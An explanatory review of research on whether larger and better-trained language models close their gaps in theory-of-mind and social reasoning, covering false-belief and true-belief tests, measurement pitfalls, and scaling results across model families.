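# Does scaling close the social-reasoning gaps of language models? Which failures shrink and which persist

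## What social reasoning is, and what it would mean for scaling to close a gap

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Since 2020 developers have made these models much larger and found new ways to train them, and the models have become far better at mathematics, programming and science. But they make systematic errors in social reasoning, which means working out what other people know, believe, want and will do, and using this to judge or act. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether those errors will disappear as the models become more capable in general.

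*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives an everyday example of social reasoning. A hears that B, A's partner, has made other plans for the evening of their anniversary dinner. Most readers immediately infer that A feels hurt, though nobody has told them so. Understanding the scene also requires tracking beliefs: B may not know what day it is, and A may not realise that B has forgotten. It requires inferring a motive too, since forgetting and not caring look much the same from outside. The motive affects how to judge B's conduct, because forgetting deserves less blame than a deliberate snub. A friend whom A phones, or an assistant program that manages B's calendar and detects the clash, would also have to decide what to tell whom, and when.

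The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) divides this list in two. It calls reasoning about mental states and social norms "implicit", which a model can do without interacting with anyone, and planning and solving tasks together with other agents "explicit". Acting on behalf of one person, such as haggling over a price for a user, fits neither label well, though people now want these systems to do it.

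Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from those states. The usual test is a short story in which somebody moves an object, followed by a question about where another character will look for it. In the false-belief condition, that character misses the move and so is wrong about where the object is, while in the true-belief condition the character sees the move and is right.

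*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes two standards for saying that a language model has theory of mind. By the first, the model's answers must match people's. By the second, it must also reach them by the same kind of computation. The paper's example is a program that gives correct products by looking them up in a stored table but cannot multiply. Much of the dispute about language models comes from mixing the two standards, since optimists mostly point to matching answers and sceptics to altered stories on which the answers stop matching. A gap can therefore close by the first standard but stay open by the second, and nearly all the evidence on scaling concerns the first.

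Theory of mind is also not a single quantity. People who score well on one test of it do not reliably score well on another. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* gave people and models six tests, including chains of belief seven levels deep ("Alice knows that Bob believes that Charlie..."), questions about the unspoken feelings of a couple in a Hemingway story, and remarks that may or may not be a hint to turn on the heater. The models matched people on several tests but made systematic errors on others, especially when they had to interpret a remark based on what the speaker knew.

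### How language models become more capable

Scaling means raising a model's general capability by using more parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), more data or more computing power. Developers can use the extra resources at three points.

In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them, over as many as trillions of words, so that the model predicts text better. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions and good replies, and then commonly on preferences, where people or another model compare two answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Finally, a model can do more computation when it answers. A reasoning model is post-trained to write out a chain of intermediate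 steps before it answers, and a longer chain uses more computing power.

All the well-known models are built on the transformer, a neural network that cuts text into short pieces and passes them in parallel through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much each earlier piece should count in representing the current one. The last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next piece.

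### The disagreement of 2022 and 2023

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on two sets of questions. SocialIQA has questions about everyday scenes, each with three possible answers. ToMi has two-answer questions about computer-generated stories in which people move objects while others are in or out of the room. The largest GPT-3 scored 55% on SocialIQA, about 30 points below people. On ToMi, it scored 90–100% on questions about where the object had been or really was, but 60% on questions about what a character believes, where guessing gives 50%. Size made little difference, as the smaller versions scored at most 55% on the belief questions.

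Some of GPT-3's wrong answers fit a different person from the one in the question. In one SocialIQA item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the question asks what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is a sensible plan for Aubrey. Across the test, it scored 5 to 15 points higher on questions about a scene's main character than on questions about anyone else.

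Sap and colleagues attributed this to the training text. Writers leave out what their readers already know, so the most obvious social facts are seldom written down. A finished text also doesn't show which words the writer rejected or how a listener understood the ones that remained. And most stories follow one protagonist and describe only that character's thoughts. More text of the same sort would repeat these omissions. Sap and colleagues proposed data that spell out people's mental states, networks with some built-in representation of people, and learning through interaction. They concluded that enlarging models was probably not the most effective route to social intelligence, which is a more careful claim than later summaries suggest. Their appendix also reports that PaLM, a larger model from Google, had reached 73% on SocialIQA, a result in tension with the small gains across GPT-3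 model sizes.

Four months later Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, argued the opposite. Human language is full of characters whose beliefs differ from each other's and from the facts. A program that predicts such language would benefit from representing those beliefs, so the ability might arise as a by-product. On newly written false-belief stories, performance rose with model size and publication date, reaching 93% for the latest version of GPT-3, and Kosinski saw no reason to expect a plateau.

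Sap and colleagues varied the size of one model, while Kosinski compared models released over time. Size alone did little in Kosinski's series. The first version of the largest GPT-3 and its open counterpart BLOOM, each with about 175 billion parameters, still did poorly. Performance jumped with later versions. Jones and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained these versions to follow instructions and had trained the last of them further with reinforcement learning. If theory of mind did emerge, post-training is at least as likely an explanation as size.

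In March 2023, Sap and colleagues retested newer models on 400 questions each from SocialIQA and ToMi. GPT-4 reached 79% on SocialIQA, within 10 points of human accuracy. But it reached only 59% on ToMi's belief questions, about the same as the largest GPT-3 had scored when given worked examples.

### What each comparison holds constant

Researchers have three comparisons at their disposal, and none isolates "capability" as such.

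The cleanest comparison is between models of different sizes in the same family. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, describe a family as the models of one provider, which typically share features such as the pretraining method and differ in size or in whether they have had instruction training. Comparing models within a family holds the developer, the basic design and most of the data roughly constant, although a developer may train its small models on less text than its large ones. The comparison also requires published model sizes, which the companies behind most closed models do not provide, so the evidence leans towards smaller, openly available models.

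Across 41 such models, Trott and colleagues found that accuracy on belief questions rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The fit was loose. The best model had 13 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family did worse. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) also found that accuracy on theory-of-mind tests rose with model size. But results from a single model family can mislead about the effect of scale. In *APRiL* (2026), a test of social awareness in Chinese, the Ministral family rose from 56 to 77 points on one task between its 3-billion and 8-billion versions, while the Qwen3 family's scores on the other task fell as the models grew.

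Users see progress as successive generations of a model, such as Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. Comparing generations holds the developer constant and, if the researcher is careful, the test. But size, data, post-training and the length of reasoning may all change at once, and usually nobody outside the company knows by how much. The comparison can therefore show that the products have improved but can hardly show why. Where users can switch a model's intermediate steps on and off, comparing the two settings is a much cleaner test because the parameters stay the same.

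Comparing models from different families holds only the test and the date constant. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the large variation between families to architecture, training data and optimisation methods together, and cannot separate their effects. The comparison can still help narrow down the cause of a failure. If models from five companies make the same mistake, one company's unusual choice of data is unlikely to be the cause. The cause may instead lie in what the families share, which includes a great deal of web text and similar training recipes.

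Claims that a failure holds "across architectures" need interpreting for the same reason. The models are almost always transformers, with what van Duijn and colleagues call small differences in components and layout, so the phrase usually means "across families of transformer models". Another kind of network might avoid a failure that all of them share. Song and colleagues attribute the gaps in theory of mind to a combination of architecture, training method and the lack of a body, which may be right but doesn't help us choose between these explanations. Their survey includes a better-controlled comparison from outside the social domain. GPT-type models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", whereas BERT, a transformer that processes text in both directions, does not show this failure.

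### Four possible results

Suppose a test has 100 questions and people answer 90 correctly on average. A researcher gives it to a small, a medium and a large model from one family. The numbers below are invented.

| Result | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Gap to people, small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 60 | 76 | 90 | 30 → 0 |
| The gap narrows | 60 | 70 | 78 | 30 → 12 |
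| The gap stays flat | 60 | 61 | 60 | 30 → 30 |
| The gap widens | 60 | 54 | 48 | 30 → 42 |

The last row shows inverse scaling, where performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. The second row is the hardest to interpret. Its gains have already shrunk from 10 points to 8, and three scores are too few to tell whether the next model would reach 90 or scores would level off at 83.

An average can also hide opposite changes. Suppose half the questions test false beliefs and half test true beliefs. From the small model to the large one, the score rises from 50% to 85% on the false-belief questions and falls from 90% to 65% on the true-belief questions. The overall score rises from 70% to 75%, so the gap appears to narrow, even though the large model is much less reliable about characters who saw everything. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* found the same pattern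 of improvement on false beliefs and decline on true ones.

Some studies measure how closely a model matches what people do, including their mistakes. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), the aim is to predict human choices, so a model that reasons more correctly than people do can end up further from matching them. In such studies, "closing the gap" means reproducing human tendencies such as risk aversion.

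### How a measurement can mislead

Test questions and their answers may be in the training data. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's data had contained part of a public collection of tests that includes the SocialIQA questions, so Sap and colleagues did not treat the 79% as near-human performance. The problem is worst when comparing models of different sizes or ages, because larger models memorise more and newer ones learn from text that appeared after a test's publication. Leaked answers can therefore produce a curve that looks like the benefit of scaling. Hu and colleagues add a variant that they call "training away", in which a company updates its model on the examples that exposed a weakness, so that those examples no longer reveal it even though it remains.

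New questions help against ordinary leakage, but a stronger check is to change a familiar situation so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, refusing gave the responder 40 points, so the responder should refuse any lower offer. Twelve models were tested on a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one, the only reasoning model in the set, switched from refusing to accepting where the new payoffs required.

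Saturation is also a common problem. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish between them. A flat line at 98% may only reflect the test's ceiling, unlike a flat line at 60%. Researchers respond by writing harder questions, with longer texts, more characters or some physics, but a model may then fail for reasons unrelated to understanding other minds. Hu and colleagues mention stories about a mislabelled bag that researchers made harder by making the bag transparent. People also did worse on such altered stories.

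Prompts and graders change between studies, and these changes can affect results even when the models stay the same. Sap and colleagues scored GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities it assigned to each answer. OpenAI's newer models no longer exposed those probabilities, so the team asked for the letter of the right answer instead. One version of GPT-3 got 53% by the old method and about 33%, no better than guessing, by the new one. In *APRiL*, deducting points for long answers moves first place from GPT-5.1 to Gemini-3.8-Flash. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which two actions were listed, one model's rate of cooperation dropped by 58 points. A comparison between years is therefore sound only if someone runs the old and new models on the same prompts with the same grader.

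The last trap is a missing human baseline, meaning the score of human participants on the same questions. Without one, the gap can't be measured, and assuming that people get everything right can badly inflate it. In the study by Trott and colleagues, people scored 82.7% and the best models 74.5%, a gap of about 8 points. Measured against a perfect score, it would be more than 25. Human baselines have weaknesses too. The 82.7% figure comes from 613 of an original 1,156 participants, because most of the others failed a check on whether they had followed the story. Jones and colleagues note that the standard human score for SocialIQA, 84%, is based on three people. ToMi had no specific human baseline.

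A model that beats a good baseline may still lack the ability being tested. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared language models with 1,907 people, and Meta's LLaMA2 models outscored the human participants on one test, recognising a faux pas. Follow-up versions of the stories showed that this lead was illusory. The models had probably tended to answer that a character did not know something, regardless of the evidence in the story.

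## The false-belief test: from failure to near-human scores

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner used stories about moved objects to study when children understand that somebody else can be wrong. Children usually understand this at four or five. Researchers now give language models similar stories. In one used by Trott and colleagues, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts the wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is out, Marta moves it to the fridge to chill. David comes back and wants to serve the wine. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to supply the next word.

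The right word is "garage". To reach it, a reader has to register that Marta moved the wine, notice that David was out at the time, and work out that his information is now old. The reader then has to answer from that old information, even though the text has just given the true location. In the true-belief version, David is at home when Marta moves the wine, so the right word is "fridge".

A program could also reach "garage" by a crude rule, such as always naming the place where the character first put the object. That rule fails on the true-belief version, so a good test includes both versions. Other crude rules pick the place the text mentions first, last or most often. The story includes the drink from the fridge to counter such rules, because it lets the text mention the garage and the fridge twice each.

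A second kind of story uses a misleading label. Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the question is what Sam believes is in it.

### Kosinski's rising scores

Contradicting Sap and colleagues, Kosinski reported that the first version of the largest GPT-3 solved about 40% of the tasks and the January 2022 version solved 70%. But this first set of tasks contained only false-belief stories, so a model could have solved every task by assuming that the character is always wrong.

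After reviewers raised problems like these, Kosinski rebuilt the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) now has 40 tasks, half about moved objects and half about misleading labels. Each task has one false-belief story and three true-belief stories that differ from it as little as possible. In the true-belief stories about moved objects, the character watches the move, is told about it, or returns to find that the object was never moved. Each story also appears with the two locations or contents swapped. Two prompts follow every version, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model solves a task only if it gets all 16 prompts right.

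GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved none of the 40 tasks. The January 2022 version of the largest GPT-3 solved 5%, the November 2022 version and the ChatGPT model of March 2023 each solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75% in June 2023. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with the average for six-year-olds in earlier studies, though those studies usually scored children less strictly. The new controls lowered the scores of the older models most. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 had scored 90% on the original stories, so most of its apparent success had depended on the lack of true-belief stories and on flaws in the wording. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%.

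Steady improvement on individual answers can produce a jump as steep as the one from 20% to 75%, because a model must get all 16 answers right to pass a task. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of individual answers right would pass about 20% of the tasks, and one that got 98% right would pass about 75%. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors are not independent, and the older models' errors clustered in the true-belief stories.

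Kosinski also fed GPT-4 some of the stories one sentence at a time. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 gave a probability of about 100% that he would look for it there. That probability held after Mark moved the cat, while GPT-4's answer about the cat's real location switched to the box. This pattern is hard to produce by counting words.

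### Beliefs about beliefs

Adults can follow longer chains than this, such as what A thinks B wants C to believe. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (May 2024), Street, Siy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could do so about as well as people. They wrote seven new stories of around 200 words, each with three to five characters and 20 statements to mark true or false. Half the statements were about plain facts. The others involved two to six nested mental states, counting the test-taker's own as the first. "David thinks the wine is in the garage" would count as second-order, and "Marta knows that David thinks so" as third-order.

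More than 29,000 people in the United Kingdom each judged one statement. The journal version by Street and colleagues, published in January 2026, gives these percentages of correct answers on the statements about mental states:

| | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 93 | 82 | 98 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 93 | 89 |
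| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 | 84 |
| PaLM | 64 | 55 | 59 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 41 | 52 |

A fifth model, Google's LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and so got half right.

The overall tie between GPT-4 and adults is solid, but the paper's further claim that GPT-4 exceeds adults at the sixth order is weak. Each order has only 14 statements, which the team presented in four slightly different ways, and the team's own test found no significant difference between GPT-4's 93% and the adults' 82%. At the fifth order, adults scored significantly higher. For the human scores, the team counted a statement as correct if most participants got it right. This ignores the minority who were wrong, so a typical individual probably scored below 90%.

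PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the most relevant models for the question of scaling. Both have 540 billion parameters and the same pretraining, but Google also trained Flan-PaLM on instructions, and it scored 25 points higher. Instruction training was not enough by itself, since GPT-3.5, with an estimated 175 billion parameters, also had it and did no better than chance. Street and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size before such training can bring out the ability, but with only five models tested, this remains a guess.

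By 2024, the best models matched people on the standard stories and on some much harder ones. In the large comparison with 1,907 people, GPT-4 also performed at human level on false-belief tests. Hu and colleagues, including Tomer Ullman, an early critic of Kosinski, accept in their 2025 review that models can succeed on tests designed for people.

### Small changes that broke the success

Ullman (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that the success depended on the familiar form of the story. He took the story of John, Mark and the cat and replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one. John puts the cat in the chest and leaves, Mark moves it to the box, and John comes back into the room, where he can see the cat in the box. GPT-3.5 still gave a 94% probability that John thinks the cat is in the chest.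 Telling the model that John looks carefully around the room did not help.

Other changes had the same effect. GPT-3.5 predicted that Sam would believe a label even when the story said that Sam couldn't read. When asked about Mark, who had moved the cat to the box, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thinks the cat is in the basket. This last error is especially informative because the change adds no new objects, and answering correctly requires no knowledge of glass or labels.

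Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. In the same way, if a machine solves a hundred easy multiplication problems but fails on 213 × 261, that one failure can suggest that it only memorised the easy answers.

To measure how common the problem was, Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested successive OpenAI models on altered versions of Kosinski's stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues.) GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object lay on them instead of in them, where anyone coming into the room would see it. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these variants. As the models improved on the standard stories, they got worse on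 the altered ones, an early sign of the decline on true-belief stories that later studies found in other models.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. Writers seldom tell stories in which someone looks for an object and finds it where they expected, so a model trained on stories learns to predict a surprise. And training models to be helpful may teach them to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

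### Replies to the critics

Kosinski answered that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures is weak evidence of how often a model fails. That reply is much weaker now that Shapira and colleagues have altered the whole set and found scores of zero. His stronger reply is that a model may fail the glass-chest story for a reason that has little to do with minds, such as not understanding what "transparent" implies. He compares this to poor children who failed an intelligence-test question because they had never heard the word "regatta".

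In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested this idea by changing the wording of the transparent-bag popcorn story a little at a time to find the step at which models went wrong. They concluded that models often miss the everyday inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

This would reconcile GPT-4's 75% in Kosinski's test with its zeros in the other. Kosinski's true-belief stories state that the character watched the move or heard about it. GPT-4 also did fairly well, at 83.3%, on the variant by Shapira and colleagues in which somebody tells the character. It failed where it had to infer from the scene what the character could see. Whether that counts as a failure of theory of mind depends partly on how the term is defined. But Ullman points out that young children understand what a person can and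 cannot see, and a model that can't infer this will often be wrong about beliefs in ordinary life, where nobody states who saw what.

Developers may also have trained their models on tests like these. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter in reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) consider this likely because scores jumped so suddenly. They argue that such training would lead a model to attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story has the usual structure, and they propose testing for this with transparent containers, which let the character see what is inside. However, a model could pick up the same habit from ordinary pretraining, since the web is full of descriptions of the classic test. Failing the transparent-container test would therefore show that a model had overlearned the pattern, but not that its developers had intended this.

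### Do newer models still fail?

Two 2026 surveys, one by Song and colleagues and one by van Duijn and colleagues, still describe leading models' success as brittle. Song and colleagues base this on experiments from 2023 and 2024, so their conclusion is weak evidence about later models.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new examples on the same principles as Ullman's, because his had been public for years. They wrote two items for each of seven alterations and gave them to four reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned one point, and a response that came close earned half a point.

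On ten of the 14 items, the models scored between 8.5 and 10 points. They now handled unreadable labels, trusted friends and characters who had written the false label themselves, with only occasional errors. On the other four items, Claude, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored zero and GPT-5 scored one point. These four items used the same two changes on which GPT-4 had scored zero three years earlier.

| Change to the moved-object story | GPT-3 (January 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Four reasoning models (de Haan and colleagues) |
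|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tells the character about the move | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% | full marks |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% | not tested |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% | no marks |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% | half marks for GPT-5, none for the others |

Ignorance of transparency can't explain the last row, because the same models did well when a transparent container had a false label. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the remaining items are easy only for someone who can picture the room. One of Claude's reasoning summaries also fits a simpler explanation, that it matched the story to a familiar task and gave the usual answer. In the story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude listed the events correctly, wrote "This is a classic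 false belief task", and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

Four items is a very small sample, and the expected answer is somewhat debatable. It assumes that Adu looks over the whole room before deciding where to search, but a person in a hurry might walk straight to the chest. Testing people on the same items would show how obvious the intended answer is. The result still makes it unlikely that progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 removed every weakness of this kind, although it removed most of those Ullman had listed. Models released since then may no longer have the remaining weaknesses.

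Looking inside the models may help explain the uneven pattern. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could separately identify what the character believed and what was true. Pushing the activity in the directions the classifiers had found changed the models' answers, so the models were apparently using this information. The representations were more reliable in larger models and in models with instruction training.

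The same machinery may not be specific to minds, though. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, mainly studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a group of attention components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components behaved the same way for a photograph that no longer matches the scene, where nobody believes anything, and even for problems that were not in ordinary language. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model does something extra for beliefs. A general mismatch detector would be enough for the wine story, but it would not by itself register that John sees the cat when he enters the room and is no longer mistaken.

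### Forty-one open models on the same stories

Most of these studies used only a few models, some of undisclosed size. In February 2026, Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

The test has 12 scenarios, one of which is the story of David, Marta and the wine. Each scenario has 16 versions, which combine four two-way choices: whether the character is present during the move, whether the last sentence says "thinks" or "looks for", which location the text mentions first, and which it mentions most recently. That makes 192 passages.

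Trott and colleagues did not ask the models for an answer. They had each model read the unfinished last sentence and recorded the probabilities it gave to the two locations as the next word. From these they calculated

log odds = log P(start) − log P(end),

where "start" is the place where the character left the object and "end" is where it is now. If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive number counts as choosing the garage, which is right if David was out and wrong if he was at home.

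The researchers used these numbers to measure both sensitivity and accuracy. A model is sensitive to what the character knows if its log odds shift reliably in the right direction when the character is present. Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive after a correction for multiple testing. A sensitive model can still be inaccurate, for example if it always prefers the fridge but prefers it less strongly when David was out. On average, the models preferred the correct location 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, 74.5% for the best models and 82.7% for people.

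The gain of about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters comes from an analysis that also included the amount of training text and whether the model had instruction training. Neither made a significant difference once the analysis controlled for size. Larger models also matched the pattern of human answers across passages more closely.

This is good evidence that larger models do better on the false-belief test across several families. It is weaker evidence that size is the cause, because the families also differ in ways other than the three factors in the analysis, such as the quality of their training text. The best model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, did roughly as well as a version of GPT-3 did on the same passages in 2023, though it is about a thirteenth of that model's estimated size.

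Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat the 13-billion-parameter model. It would therefore be wrong to extend the trend line and conclude that a model ten times larger than the best one would match people.

People and models were both more likely to choose the old location when the sentence said "David thinks" than when it said "David looks for". English speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt the belief, and a model can learn this from text. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the range for the models. Whether the character had seen the move affected people much more than any model, and no model's probabilities could fully account for the effect in people. Trott and colleagues take this to mean that exposure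 to language explains some of people's ability to reason about beliefs, but perhaps not all of it.

The 8-point gap to human scores may not apply to the leading commercial systems, which Trott and colleagues deliberately left out and think could plausibly do better. The test also differs greatly from how people use an assistant, because the model completes a sentence without a chance to reason first. Rewording the passages as questions raised the average of the instruction-trained models from 59.4% to 62% but did not improve the best ones.

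## True beliefs: an error that grows with model size

A program that always names the place where the object used to be gets every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong. A program that always names the current place does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both story types, each program scores 50% without using any information about what the character saw.

One way to detect this is to compare how often a model names the old place when the character missed the move with how often it does so when the character watched it. The difference is 100 percentage points for a perfect reader and zero for both of these programs.

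Some of the failures in the last section were errors about true beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Ullman's changes to the stories remove the character's false belief. But those stories also test whether a model understands transparency. In a simpler test, the character watches the object being moved.

### Seventeen open models

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, by Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (March 2026), scored the two kinds of story separately. The team gave the 192 passages of Trott and colleagues to 17 open-weight models from six families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, K2-V2 and Llama 3), ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Like Trott and colleagues, they counted the location to which a model assigned the higher probability as the next word as its answer.

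The team analysed the answers with a Bayesian logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a model or a passage changes the chance of a correct answer. The features were the model's size, its stage of training, whether the character saw the move, the wording of the last sentence, and all combinations of these. The regression works in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. A probability of 50% gives log odds of 0, and 73% gives about 1. Because the regression is Bayesian, each estimate comes with a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The team treated an effect as reliable if its range excluded zero.

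Each extra billion parameters raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.05 (range 0.04 to 0.07). At that rate, going from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters would lift a score of 50% to about 65%. But in a regression with combined features, such a figure usually describes one reference case, here probably the false-belief stories, rather than an average over all the stories. When the team plotted the two kinds of story separately, accuracy rose strongly with model size on false beliefs and fell on true beliefs.

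### How one verb changes the answer

Half the passages end with an unfinished sentence about a belief, like "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and half with one about an action, like "Ed goes to get the keys from the". Both are meant to elicit the place where Ed believes the keys are, so the wording should make no difference.

The wording had a large effect. Models did better on false-belief stories with "thinks" and better on true-belief stories with the action wording. In the regression, switching from "thinks" to the action wording changed the log odds of a correct answer by −1.11, with an extra term of +2.07 for true-belief stories. On the usual reading of such terms, the switch lowers the log odds by 1.11 in a false-belief story and raises them by 0.96 (2.07 − 1.11) in a true-belief story. A model that got 70% of false-belief stories right with "thinks" would then get about 43% right with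 the action wording, while a score of 50% on true-belief stories would rise to about 72%.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain this by comparing "thinks" with "knows". Someone who says that Alex knows the shop is open accepts that it is open. A speaker who is sure it is open would seldom say that Alex *thinks* so, because "knows" fits better. Listeners therefore take "thinks" as a hint, which linguists call an anti-presupposition, that the speaker has doubts or disagrees. If writers mostly use "thinks" where a belief and the facts may differ, a model trained to predict their text can learn to expect a mismatch after the verb. In a story with only two locations, expecting a mismatch favors the old one, which is correct only if Ed missed the move.

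This hint may be much easier to learn from text than the events of a story. Trott and colleagues suggest that it comes from the word itself, whereas tracking a belief requires representing the whole situation and what each character is likely to know.

Trott and colleagues found that the hint affects larger models more, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found about the same effect at every size. A growing effect could by itself explain much of the decline on true beliefs. Otherwise, something else must grow with size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models also learn the usual plot of a false-belief story, and that its influence combines with that of the verb.

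### Four sizes of OLMo 2

The clearest figures come from OLMo 2. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the model's training data and many intermediate versions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data for the test passages and found none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of pretraining. Each figure is based on 48 passages.

| Parameters | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
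|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29.2 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| 7 billion | 56.2 | 4.2 | 68.8 | 100 |
| 13 billion | 93.8 | 54.2 | 18.8 | 89.6 |
| 32 billion | 97.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 75.0 |

The smallest model named the object's current location about three times in four, regardless of the wording or what the character had seen. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always named it after "goes to get", so it got every true-belief question right but only two of the 48 false-belief questions. After "thinks", its answers were split much more evenly.

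At 13 billion parameters the preference had reversed. After "thinks", this model got 45 of the 48 false-belief passages right but only nine of the 48 true-belief passages. In the other 39, it gave a higher probability to the old place although the character had watched the move. Changing the verb brought its true-belief score back up to almost 90%. The 32-billion model did somewhat better on true beliefs with "thinks", at 35.4%, but still far worse than the 1-billion model. (One sentence in the paper states that "thinks" hurts on false beliefs, but its own table and regression show the opposite.)

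Larger models generally made more use of what the character had seen. With the action wording, the 13-billion model named the old place in 54% of the stories where the character missed the move and in 10% of those where the character watched, a difference of 44 points. From the smallest model to the largest, this difference was 2, 4, 44 and 58 points with the action wording, and 4, 25, 13 and 33 points with "thinks". Accuracy over all 192 passages also rose, from 52% to 57%, 64% and 73%. But the larger models also developed a general preference for the old place, which "thinks" made stronger, and on true beliefs this preference outweighed their better use of the evidence.

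The exact numbers are less certain than this pattern. The 48 passages behind each figure are variations on only 12 scenarios. Trott and colleagues also got different results from the same model family. Their 13-billion-parameter model was among the best at about 74.5% and beat the 32-billion one, while here it reached 64% and came second. The teams used different versions of the models and differently calculated the probability of a location whose name a model splits into several pieces.

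### When the preference appears in training

To see when the pattern starts, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 versions of each OLMo 2 model, saved at regular intervals during pretraining. They used a stricter score, which counted a story as solved only if the model got it right with both wordings. The gap between true-belief and false-belief scores grew during pretraining, with small models ending up better on true beliefs and larger ones better on false beliefs. The tendency to answer with the old place therefore came from predicting text, before any training on instructions or human preferences.

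The 7-billion model learned grammar much earlier, passing 80% on a test of 67 grammatical phenomena within 25 billion tokens (the short pieces into which a model cuts text) and staying there. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to beat chance on the belief stories with any consistency, and its scores kept fluctuating after that. When the team tested every saved version of this model, neighbouring versions often differed considerably, so the curves cannot show exactly when the preference appeared.

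The test passages aren't in the training data, but models could still have learned the preference from the many descriptions of the classic test on the web. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose pretraining a model on text with all such stories removed. If the preference still appeared, the verb would be the more likely source.

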